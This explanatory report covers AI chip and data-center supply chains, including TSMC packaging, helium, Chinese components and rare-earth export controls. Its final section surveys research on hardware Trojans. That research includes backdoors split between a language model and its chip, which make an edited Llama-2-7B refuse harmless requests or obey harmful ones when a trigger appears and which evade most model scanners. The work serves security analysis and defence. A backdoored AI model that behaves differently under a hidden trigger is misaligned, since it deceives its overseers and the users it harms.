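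TSMC is quickly expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report, puts it at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026) notes in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A rival with a building but no equipment would therefore need most of a year before it could begin trial production, and more time to lower its failure rate.

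Some packaging work may already be moving to Malaysia, where Intel has packaging plants. Malaysia received 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026. Export statistics do not show what the buyers did with the memory, so this is only a hint that Intel's method is in use on a large scale.

The substrate beneath the package carries power and signals to the circuit board. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the largest makers, and AT&S in Austria is one of the few in Europe. Manufacturers build the substrate's wiring in layers separated by an insulating film, which has fewer suppliers than the substrate itself and comes mostly from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Ajinomoto says its share is nearly 100 percent for the world's major personal computers. That figure doesn't cover AI accelerators, but large processors in both markets use the film.

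The core of the substrate contains glass cloth, which keeps the substrate from warping as the chip heats up. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the low-expansion cloth that large AI packages need. This cloth ran short in 2025, and Nittobo's main expansion was not due until 2027. Other glassmakers can weave cloth, but theirs must match Nittobo's in purity and behavior under heat, and substrate makers and chip designers must then test it in finished packages. Finding a replacement therefore takes a year or more, even though the cloth costs little compared with the chip.

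### Photoresists and high-purity quartz

Before each exposure, a factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light hits it. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make most of the photoresist for EUV machines. Factories tune each process to a particular formula, so switching to a rival's product takes months of tests. In early 2019, a substandard batch of photoresist ruined wafers at TSMC and reduced its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million.

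Later that year Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea during a political dispute. Samsung and SK Hynix scrambled for supplies, including photoresist from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Neither company had to stop production, but Japan was still approving many shipments, so a complete cut-off could have gone much worse.

Further up the chain, wafer makers depend on high-purity quartz, much of which comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. They melt silicon in quartz crucibles and pull out a crystal, which they slice into wafers. Impurities in the crucible would spoil the crystal. Estimates of the town's share of the world's suitable quartz range from about 70 to 90 percent, but no official body publishes one. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, but the two operators restarted within weeks and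 chip production did not visibly suffer. Crucible makers hold stocks that can cover an interruption of weeks, but might not cover the loss of the mines for a year.

### Helium and the 2026 war

The chip industry's largest real test of a supply cut-off in 2026 involved gases. Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no affordable substitute works as well. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan estimates that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths are a separate problem.

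Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's helium until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reported that Iranian strikes also hit Qatar's infrastructure and that Russia, another large producer, restricted its exports in April. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026).

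Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). From that share alone, a buyer might have expected factories to close.

Nothing public suggests that the helium shortage reduced AI chip production. In April, TSMC's Huang said that the company had a safety stock and several suppliers in different regions, and that he expected no near-term effect on operations (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41 percent higher in dollars than a year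 earlier. By November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace, had still not heard of any chip plant shutting down.

The helium disruption raised prices. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30 percent on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). One supplier also rationed deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota. GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, expected the disruption to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2026). Helium is a small part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can pay more for it than most other users and still make money.

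Chipmakers could also buy helium elsewhere. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Once purified, helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar, but another foundry's processors can't replace TSMC's in the same way.

Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, describes the shift as a new dependence on one country. The US government can no longer draw on its old reserve, because it completed the sale of the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024. In October 2026 the Energy Department named helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers. Stockpiling is of limited help because liquid helium slowly boils away in storage.

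### New factories outside Taiwan

TSMC is spending heavily abroad. In July it added $100 billion to its planned spending in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, to build packaging plants and factories for 2-nanometer and later processes. Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the new money, saying it would depend on the market. TSMC is installing equipment in its second Arizona factory, which should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the company's October earnings call. TSMC also plans to make 3-nanometer chips in Japan and is studying sites in Texas.

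TSMC still plans to put about 70 percent of its new advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, building 13 there and five or six elsewhere over the next several years. The count ignores differences in plant size, but Taiwan's share seems unlikely to fall quickly under these plans. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028.

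American factories also cost more. CSIS estimates that a plant for older logic chips costs 10 percent more to build and 35 percent more to run in the United States than in Taiwan, even after existing subsidies. It also cites TSMC's retired founder, Morris Chang, who said that a chip made in Arizona costs 50 percent more to produce. TSMC's finance staff expect factories abroad to reduce the company's gross margin by two to four percentage points over the next several years. TSMC can afford that reduction because its gross margin is about 66 percent.

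A wafer made in Arizona still needs advanced packaging, HBM and a substrate before it can become a working accelerator. Most HBM comes from South Korea, and the substrate probably comes from Japan or Taiwan. AsiaAI.FYI lists the share of Arizona's output that must travel to Taiwan for packaging as something to watch. The packaging company Amkor began building a large plant in Arizona in 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028. SK Hynix has planned an HBM packaging plant in Indiana for about the same time. Until such plants are running at scale, a blockade of Taiwan could leave too little packaging capacity for wafers made in the US.

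The last stage, server assembly, depends less on Asia. According to CSIS, Mexico exported $80 billion of servers to the United States in 2025, almost as much as Taiwan did. But server factories in Mexico still depend on the supply of packaged chips.

Brackett argues that early government measures have come nowhere near solving the concentration of chipmaking, and she wants Congress to extend incentives to packaging, testing and assembly. Another wafer factory in Arizona adds little security against a blockade if its wafers have to cross the Pacific for packaging and then return, so packaging plants may be a better use of the next subsidy.

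### Weakness or leverage?

Some analysts see concentration in friendly countries as an advantage. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines because China has no equivalent supplier to turn to. If ten countries made EUV machines, one reluctant government could undo the policy. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative is based on a related idea, that allies should coordinate their supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals.

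In Brackett's judgement, export controls have slowed China's AI ambitions without crippling them. She points to smuggling, weak enforcement and China's growing domestic industry. Each new restriction also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers, whose inferior products they might otherwise avoid. The leverage that export controls provide probably shrinks with use, although at the EUV stage it has lasted for years.

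A second difficulty is that whichever government controls the supplier holds the leverage. The United States has influence over ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from San Diego, but the Dutch government issues the export licenses. Allies can also use this leverage against one another, as Japan did against South Korea in 2019, and the United States has threatened broad tariffs on imported chips. CSIS estimates that a 100 percent tariff on all semiconductors and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of American data centers by 2030. A technology trade association paid for that study, and CSIS does not expect a tariff that high, but even a much lower one would raise costs for American buyers.

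Friendship also offers no protection against war or accident. Qatar never refused to sell helium to Taiwan, yet the shipments stopped.

The balance between leverage and risk therefore differs from step to step. ASML's monopoly mostly gives the allied countries leverage, since its main factory is far from any likely front line and its customers can work for a while without new machines. TSMC is a serious weakness for buyers because its location is dangerous, its chips have no equivalent elsewhere and its customers hold little stock. Export controls depend on who owns the technology and who can license it, so a TSMC factory in Arizona or Japan preserves most of the leverage over China while reducing the danger from a blockade of Taiwan.

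Taiwan has more to lose from that solution. Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives China a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to help Taiwan if it does. The argument is hard to test because peace could have many other causes. The shield could also fail, since China might decide that reunification is worth more than chips. Still, a government that believes in the shield has good reason to keep the newest factories at home, even when the United States and TSMC's largest customers would prefer more of them elsewhere.

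## Which parts of AI data centers come from China?

Chinese companies make few of the advanced chips in American data centers, but they supply many of the parts around them. They lead the world in optical transceivers, circuit boards and batteries, and they refine most of the special metals used in magnets, lasers and glass fiber. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. China scores 3.0 for critical raw materials, compared with 0.1 for the United States. For semiconductors, China scores 0.6 and America's partners score 2.5.

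### Servers and their circuit boards

Final assembly of servers for the American market has mostly left China. The Coalition for a Prosperous America compiled these shares of US imports by value from customs data.

| Customs category | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 | Largest supplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computers | 51% | 4% | Mexico, 36% |
| Transformers and related equipment | 27% | 10% | Mexico, 18% |
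| Switchgear | 14% | 6% | Mexico, 40% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 44% | 59% | China, 59% |

Taiwan's share of the computer category rose from 8 to 34 percent, and Vietnam's from 2 to 14 percent. American tariffs on Chinese computing equipment, which passed 100 percent in April 2025, gave manufacturers a strong reason to move production out of China. US controls on chip exports also limited what Chinese factories could assemble. The figures also include goods for other uses, such as phone chargers under transformers and car batteries under batteries.

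Trade figures record only where a product was assembled, so the fall from 51 to 4 percent does not show that production of the parts also moved. No public figure gives the Chinese share of the parts in an AI server built in Mexico or Taiwan.

Some of the printed circuit boards in AI data centers, which hold the chips and carry power and signals between them, probably come from China. China makes more than half of the world's boards by value. The United States makes about 4 percent, down from about 30 percent in 2000. Boards for AI servers are among the hardest to make because they have dozens of copper layers that must line up precisely. Victory Giant, a company in Guangdong province, is one of NVIDIA's main board suppliers.

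Taiwanese companies such as Unimicron and Gold Circuit also make advanced boards, so a buyer has alternatives. But each board is specific to one product, and a new supplier has to make samples and pass months of tests. It is also hard to say which boards count as Chinese, because China's Victory Giant has been building factories in Southeast Asia, while TTM, the largest American board maker, has plants in China.

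### Optical transceivers

AI data centers need large numbers of transceivers because thousands of accelerators constantly exchange data. One cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 machines requires nearly 18,500, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped almost 20 million high-speed transceiver modules in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

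The Chinese company Zhongji Innolight sold the most by a wide margin. Its main Chinese rival is Eoptolink. In 2024 Innolight earned 87 percent of its revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78 percent, mostly in North America.

Published estimates of China's share differ because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's modules in 2025 but earned about 60 percent of revenue from data-communication modules. If both figures cover the same products, Chinese modules sold for about a quarter less, on average, than modules from elsewhere.

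The lower figure of 56 percent comes from TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), which estimates Chinese companies' share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Capacity means what their factories could make for customers rather than what they sold. Three exporters to North America, Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, account for 46 of the 56 percentage points.

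None of these figures covers only American AI data centers, where the Chinese share could be higher. Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) puts Innolight's 2025 share at over 40 percent for modules that carry 800 gigabits per second, and at 50 to 70 percent for the newest modules, which carry twice as much. Xinhua is China's state news agency and was celebrating Chinese industry, but Counterpoint also describes Innolight as dominant in fast modules for American cloud companies.

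Chinese module makers in turn depend on American and Japanese suppliers. They buy their signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers from Lumentum and Coherent in the US and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies had only 16 percent of world capacity in 2025 for the two kinds of laser in shortest supply, but expects their share to reach 28 percent by 2028. If the US government cut off the chips and lasers, Innolight would struggle to fill its orders, but its American customers would run short of modules.

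Buying American lasers does not fully remove the dependence on China, because those lasers need wafers of indium phosphide, a crystal that emits light at the wavelengths used in optical fiber. China has required export licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025. AXT, a Californian company and one of the largest makers of the wafers, produces them in China. TrendForce warns that tighter Chinese controls on these materials would widen the shortage of transceivers.

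Counterpoint doubts that Western module makers could replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within 12 to 24 months. The Western makers have advanced designs, but lack the clean rooms, automated packaging lines and experience of making millions of modules with few faults. Lumentum and Coherent would also have to choose between using scarce lasers in their own modules and selling the lasers to other companies.

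Innolight and Eoptolink already have high-volume production lines in Thailand. These lines would help if fighting or an export ban stopped shipments from China, but the Chinese parent companies would still control the factories, so the modules would still come from an adversary's suppliers. American regulators considered restricting new Chinese transceiver models in 2026 but left transceivers out of a September rule, the Korean news site iNews24 reported.

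### Transformers, switchgear and batteries

Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to levels a data center can use. Switchgear distributes the power and disconnects a circuit when something goes wrong. Batteries smooth sudden changes in demand and take over during a power cut. Inverters turn the batteries' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses.

RAND's *Evaluating AI Energy Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (June 2026) identifies the critical electrical equipment for AI data centers, the weaknesses in its supply, and their effect on the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It concludes that supply problems can hold back power from the public grid, generation on the customer's side of the meter, and off-grid "bridge power". For example, a developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid still needs transformers and switchgear. RAND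 also warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, although data centers are only one cause.

China's share of this equipment varies widely by type. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) found that China supplied over half of US imports of low-voltage transformers. Its share of the whole transformer category is only 10 percent. Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the main foreign suppliers of the largest transformers, but imports of high-power units from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

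Some Chinese transformers may also reach the United States through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion, and Vietnam's transformer exports to the United States grew by about the same amount. The Coalition for a Prosperous America treats this match as a sign that exporters are relabeling Chinese goods to avoid tariffs. The match is a reason to investigate, but new Vietnamese factories that buy Chinese components or Vietnam's own demand for transformers would produce a similar pattern.

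Switchgear gives less cause for concern. Over the same period, Mexico shipped $41.5 billion of it to the United States and bought only about $0.5 billion from China. Mexican factories must therefore have done most of the manufacturing, although these figures do not count Chinese components that arrived under other customs categories.

Data centers depend on China most clearly for batteries. Data centers and power grids increasingly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which are cheaper than other lithium-ion types, last longer and are less likely to overheat. China makes more than 98 percent of the world's LFP cells and 99 percent of the material for their cathodes, the positive electrodes. By early 2026, American factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year, up from 7 in 2023, but most of the cells and nearly all the cathode material still came from abroad.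 In July 2025, China also restricted exports of the technology for making LFP cathodes, making it harder for others to catch up.

Data centers that could not get LFP batteries could use other types at a higher price. Lead-acid batteries still provide most of the emergency backup in American data centers, but they need antimony, another metal whose exports China has restricted.

Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). The laboratory is concerned about tampering as well as supply because many of these devices accept commands over a network.

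### Did missing parts delay half of America's data centers?

In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that about half of the US data centers planned for the year would be delayed or canceled. The estimate came from Sightline Climate (2026), a market intelligence firm, which had counted roughly 140 large projects due to open that year, with a combined capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Builders had started on only about 5 gigawatts. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline judged that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

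That forecast covered delays worldwide. TechSpot applied the same range to the United States and added cancellations. On April 1 Bloomberg used Sightline's American data in an article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts, and other outlets made stronger claims, as in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Sightline's own analyst was less pessimistic, telling Axios for *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that the year was on track to beat the record set in 2025, when nearly 6 gigawatts opened.

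Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that even the original count was badly wrong. They found from satellite images that just two of the largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their forecast for large cloud companies' data centers at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and their forecast for rented space by less than 5 percent.

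SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and outsiders cannot check most of its data, but its criticism of Sightline's method is convincing. Sightline's total included projects that developers had announced without ordering equipment or securing power, and such projects are late only if their original dates were realistic. One example is Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus that was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images showed no construction there.

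Nobody has published an estimate of how much delay Chinese parts caused. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that Sightline attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, and notes that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect a large Oracle campus in New Mexico to slip to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline. At a site in New Jersey, late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months to the first phase, and slow installation then added more.

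The equipment shortage also extends beyond China. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, reports that domestic factories met only 20 percent of US demand for large power transformers in 2025 and that buyers may wait up to four years. Hitachi Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric are booked up for three or four years on their main product lines. One small transformer component from the German company Reinhausen takes three to five years to arrive.

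Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Chinese manufacturers are quietly easing the shortage, and that Elon Musk's xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. Chinese equipment therefore probably prevented more delays in 2026 than it caused. A sudden cut-off of this equipment would be much more harmful because other manufacturers have little spare capacity.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

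Data centers use small amounts of many metals whose supply China dominates. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used to make very strong magnets for cooling fans, disk drives and chipmaking machines. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working at high temperatures, and China refines nearly all of both. Another rare earth, yttrium, is used in heat-resistant coatings for gas turbines. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) links yttrium to data centers because their developers are rushing to buy turbines for their own power plants.

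China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in efficient power-supply chips and some lasers. Germanium is added to the core of glass fiber to help keep light inside. Goujon and colleagues put China's share of germanium production at about 79 percent and warn that tighter supply could slow fiber production. The average price of China's fiber and cable exports roughly tripled in the year to March 2026, but rising demand from AI could explain much of the increase.

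China began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, after the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. It has since added stricter rules and paused some of them. Many of the rules apply to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Chinese measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Requires licenses for gallium and germanium | In force |
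| December 2024, first clause | Bans dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Generally bans dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; tightens checks on graphite | Paused until January 27, 2027 |
| April 2025 | Requires licenses for certain rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Extends rare earth controls to more metals and to some foreign-made goods; adds some industrial diamonds and battery technology | Paused until January 10, 2027 |

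Under China's October 2025 rules, a company in any country would have needed a Chinese license to export a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. For a $200 motor, 20 cents' worth would have been enough. The rules also called for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses.

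Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce such a rule on every shipment. But China could do plenty of damage by refusing licenses to just a few important companies. Manufacturers would also have to trace tiny amounts of metal through several tiers of suppliers, which few can do.

China suspended the October rules and the second clause of the December 2024 ban for a year in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but on November 9 China extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24 it did the same for the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, as Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*.

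In the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the second extension a sign of goodwill. The extension avoided an immediate cut-off, but replacing a one-year pause with a two-month one also keeps pressure on American negotiators, who were still seeking a lasting trade deal. A manufacturer ordering metal for delivery in spring 2027 can't know whether the ban will be back by then. It can't easily build a large reserve either, because the licensing system lets Chinese officials limit how much each foreign buyer gets.

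New sources will take years to develop. Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. Germanium may be easier to source, since producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium already have a small supply network. Cloud companies could help that network grow by promising to buy the metal at a minimum price, which would protect new producers if cheap Chinese supplies returned.

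## Could a chip be altered during design or fabrication, and would anyone notice?

A hardware Trojan usually consists of two circuits. The trigger detects a particular condition, such as a rare input or a certain number of calculations. The payload then causes the harm, perhaps by shutting the chip down, leaking a secret key or changing a result. Until the condition occurs, the chip works normally. The US Defense Department first discussed the danger publicly in 2005, according to slides by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. It also runs a Trusted Foundry program for its own chips.

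An operator can't remove a Trojan built into a chip with a software update, and it may remain effective for as long as the chip is in use. But the attacker has to choose the trigger and payload long before the chip reaches a data center, and can't correct mistakes afterwards.

### Who could add a Trojan

A vendor of licensed circuit blocks, an engineer at the design company or a worker at the foundry could add a Trojan. A compromised design tool could also add one while converting the designer's logic into a layout, and someone could insert one by altering the design files on their way to the foundry.

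*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), scores these attackers from 0 to 10. It gives a 10 to a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the circuit blocks. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer the most dangerous because someone who knows the circuit well can choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit. The scores are expert judgments and indicate only the order of severity.

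The white paper ranks manufacturers lower on the grounds that a foundry has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where inspectors may find it. Research published in 2026 weakens that argument by showing that a foundry can sometimes do harm just by rewiring or swapping existing parts. Rekhi and colleagues also want strong protection for the testing stage, since a dishonest tester could let altered chips through.

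### Experiments on AI accelerators

Researchers often study Trojans with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading a file. This lets them test a hardware change without paying a foundry to make a new chip.

In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues split a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it. They edited the model so that up to three of its neurons, the units that compute its intermediate values, produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger such as a small red square. A circuit in the chip detects those values and changes the answer to one the attacker chose. On unaltered hardware, the edited model gives the right answer even when the trigger is present, so someone who scans only the model finds no misbehavior.

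Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026). Forcing one fixed answer would not produce sensible text, so they stored the unwanted behavior in the model's weights and used the chip to supply an internal signal that switches it on. In one test, an edited version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, refused 99.7 percent of harmless requests containing the trigger when run on the altered hardware, and 9.4 percent when run on normal hardware. In another test, the attack made safety-trained models comply with harmful requests about 82 percent of the time.

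The trigger can also be a word that the model itself writes, which a filter on users' prompts would not catch. Most of the model scanners the team tried performed poorly. One that looks for this kind of safety failure caught 93 to 97 percent of cases when the harmful text began at the start of the answer, but only 5 to 12 percent when it began 32 tokens, or word fragments, later.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack on FINN, an open-source design tool that converts a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. The altered tool added a counter that activates the payload after a set number of images, without changing the model. FINN's check tries a single input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reached its limit. Anyone who ran a few dozen images through the finished board would have noticed the worst versions, but the limit in the experiment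 was only five images, and a real attacker could set it much higher.

An attack can even work without a trigger or payload circuit. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, swapped the wires that lead into adders, the small circuits inside a chip's multipliers. Because A + B equals B + A, the swap doesn't change the results, but it puts certain transistors under stress for more of the time, so they wear out early. As they wear, they slow down, until the multiplier no longer finishes in time and produces errors. Chipmakers allow some margin for normal aging, so accuracy holds steady at first. After four simulated years, it had fallen on average by 51 percentage points for one common type of image-recognition network and 14 points for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

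| Experiment | Platform | Size of the hardware change | Largest effect | Checks evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amgain and colleagues, image models | Custom accelerators | As little as 0.01% more area and power | Wrong answer for every triggered image in three standard collections | Scans of the model |
| Amgain and colleagues, language models | FPGA design | 4 logic blocks added to 232,998; 0.07% more power | 99.9% of triggered requests refused | Most model scanners; simulation with up to 100,000 random inputs |
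| Ahmed and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board | Up to 6.71% more logic blocks | Accuracy on handwritten digits cut from 92.96% to 10.12% | The design tool's own simulation |
| Heidary and Joardar | Simulated 22-nanometer chip | None added, only rewiring | Accuracy down by up to 64 points after four years | No detection method tried |

### How far the results apply to leading AI chips

None of these researchers altered a leading AI chip, and no public case shows that anyone else has. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that nobody has observed such attacks on AI accelerators on a wide scale. They point to a reported backdoor in a military-grade FPGA, which researchers in Britain described in 2012. The manufacturer denied having designed a way around the chip's security, and some experts thought the backdoor was a leftover testing feature.

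The language-model results also come from two different setups. The team measured the Trojan's size on an accelerator design for a toy model with about 260,000 parameters, but attacked models with up to 70 billion. The comparison logic might stay small on a larger accelerator, but nobody has built one to find out.

General-purpose GPUs, such as those NVIDIA sells, would be a harder target for a split backdoor, and the 2025 study leaves them out. A custom accelerator may always compute a given neuron in the same place, so a Trojan can monitor it. On a GPU, software determines which circuit handles which number, and this changes with the model and the software version. The attacker must also control both the hardware and the model, which is realistic when a customer hands its model to a supplier to be built into a device, but much less so when an AI company trains a model itself and loads it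 onto chips it bought.

Attacks that don't depend on the model are more relevant to large data centers. Heidary and Joardar expect their rewiring to work on ordinary processors and GPUs, which also contain adders. A Trojan that disabled a processor's security checks would help an intruder regardless of which model was running. But making chips wear out early seems a poor way to attack a data center, because the attacker can't choose when they fail and the owner may replace them within a few years anyway.

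All four experiments assume that the attacker is already inside a supplier or controls its tools. They are good evidence of how little an insider would need to change, but they provide no evidence about how hard it is to get into NVIDIA's design team or TSMC's mask shop.

### Checks on the design and tests of the chip

Designers can look for Trojans before sending a design to a foundry by reviewing the code of a licensed block, simulating it, or using software that searches for suspicious structures. Many such programs look for parts of a circuit that almost never switch, since a trigger is usually inactive. The language-model Trojan evades this check because each of its comparisons switches for about half of all inputs, and only the combination is rare. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways to use AI to find Trojans and tries them on an AI accelerator.

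A design check cannot reveal a change made later at the foundry. Designers can try to leave a dishonest foundry little room for changes, for example by filling the empty spaces in a layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on layouts for a 7-nanometer process, which is much closer to the processes used for today's AI chips than those in most Trojan research. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect the layouts, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best-optimized layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest used only design files, so it does not show whether anyone would have found the Trojans in finished chips.

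After fabrication, testers feed inputs to the chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This detects faults well but is bad at detecting Trojans with rare triggers. If a Trojan responds to only one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers every second would need nearly 600 years, on average, to hit it. Researchers therefore look for inputs that are more likely than random ones to trigger a Trojan. *COVERT* (2026) applies statistical methods of this kind to off-the-shelf hardware, whose design the buyer cannot access.

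Comparing a suspect chip with a trusted sample, called a golden reference, works only if the sample is unaltered. If someone changed the mask, every chip from that production run has the same Trojan, so comparing two of them won't reveal it. The comparison is more useful when an attacker altered only some of the chips.

Side-channel measurement means checking a chip for physical traces of extra circuitry, such as a slight rise in power use, a delay or a change in the chip's electromagnetic field. It can work even if the trigger never fires, because an idle Trojan still uses a little power. But chips of the same design differ slightly from one another, and these differences can hide a small Trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the detection limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On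 a chip with 100 billion transistors, a Trojan with fewer than about 10 million would then escape detection. Measuring one region at a time should improve on that, and methods have advanced since 2015, but a Trojan of a few dozen transistors would still be extremely hard to find.

Neither study of split backdoors tried side-channel measurement. Amgain and colleagues argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide such small changes, which is plausible but untested. Designers could instead build a Trojan detector into the chip, but a dishonest foundry could disable the detector.

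### Imaging the finished chip

The most direct check is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design. Engineers grind or etch the chip down to the layer they want to see and scan it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, but it can reveal a dormant Trojan without activating it.

Puschner and colleagues published the best-known public test in 2023, using four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one team altered the design files. Another team, which didn't know what had changed, searched for places where the chips and files differed. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard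 cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip.

That is a low rate, about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. But at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

The researchers hoped that cleaner images and better software would solve the problem at 28 nanometers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images and found they were only partly right. The new method compared cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise. It caught all the planted changes. On the 65-nanometer chip, however, it raised more false alarms than the old method.

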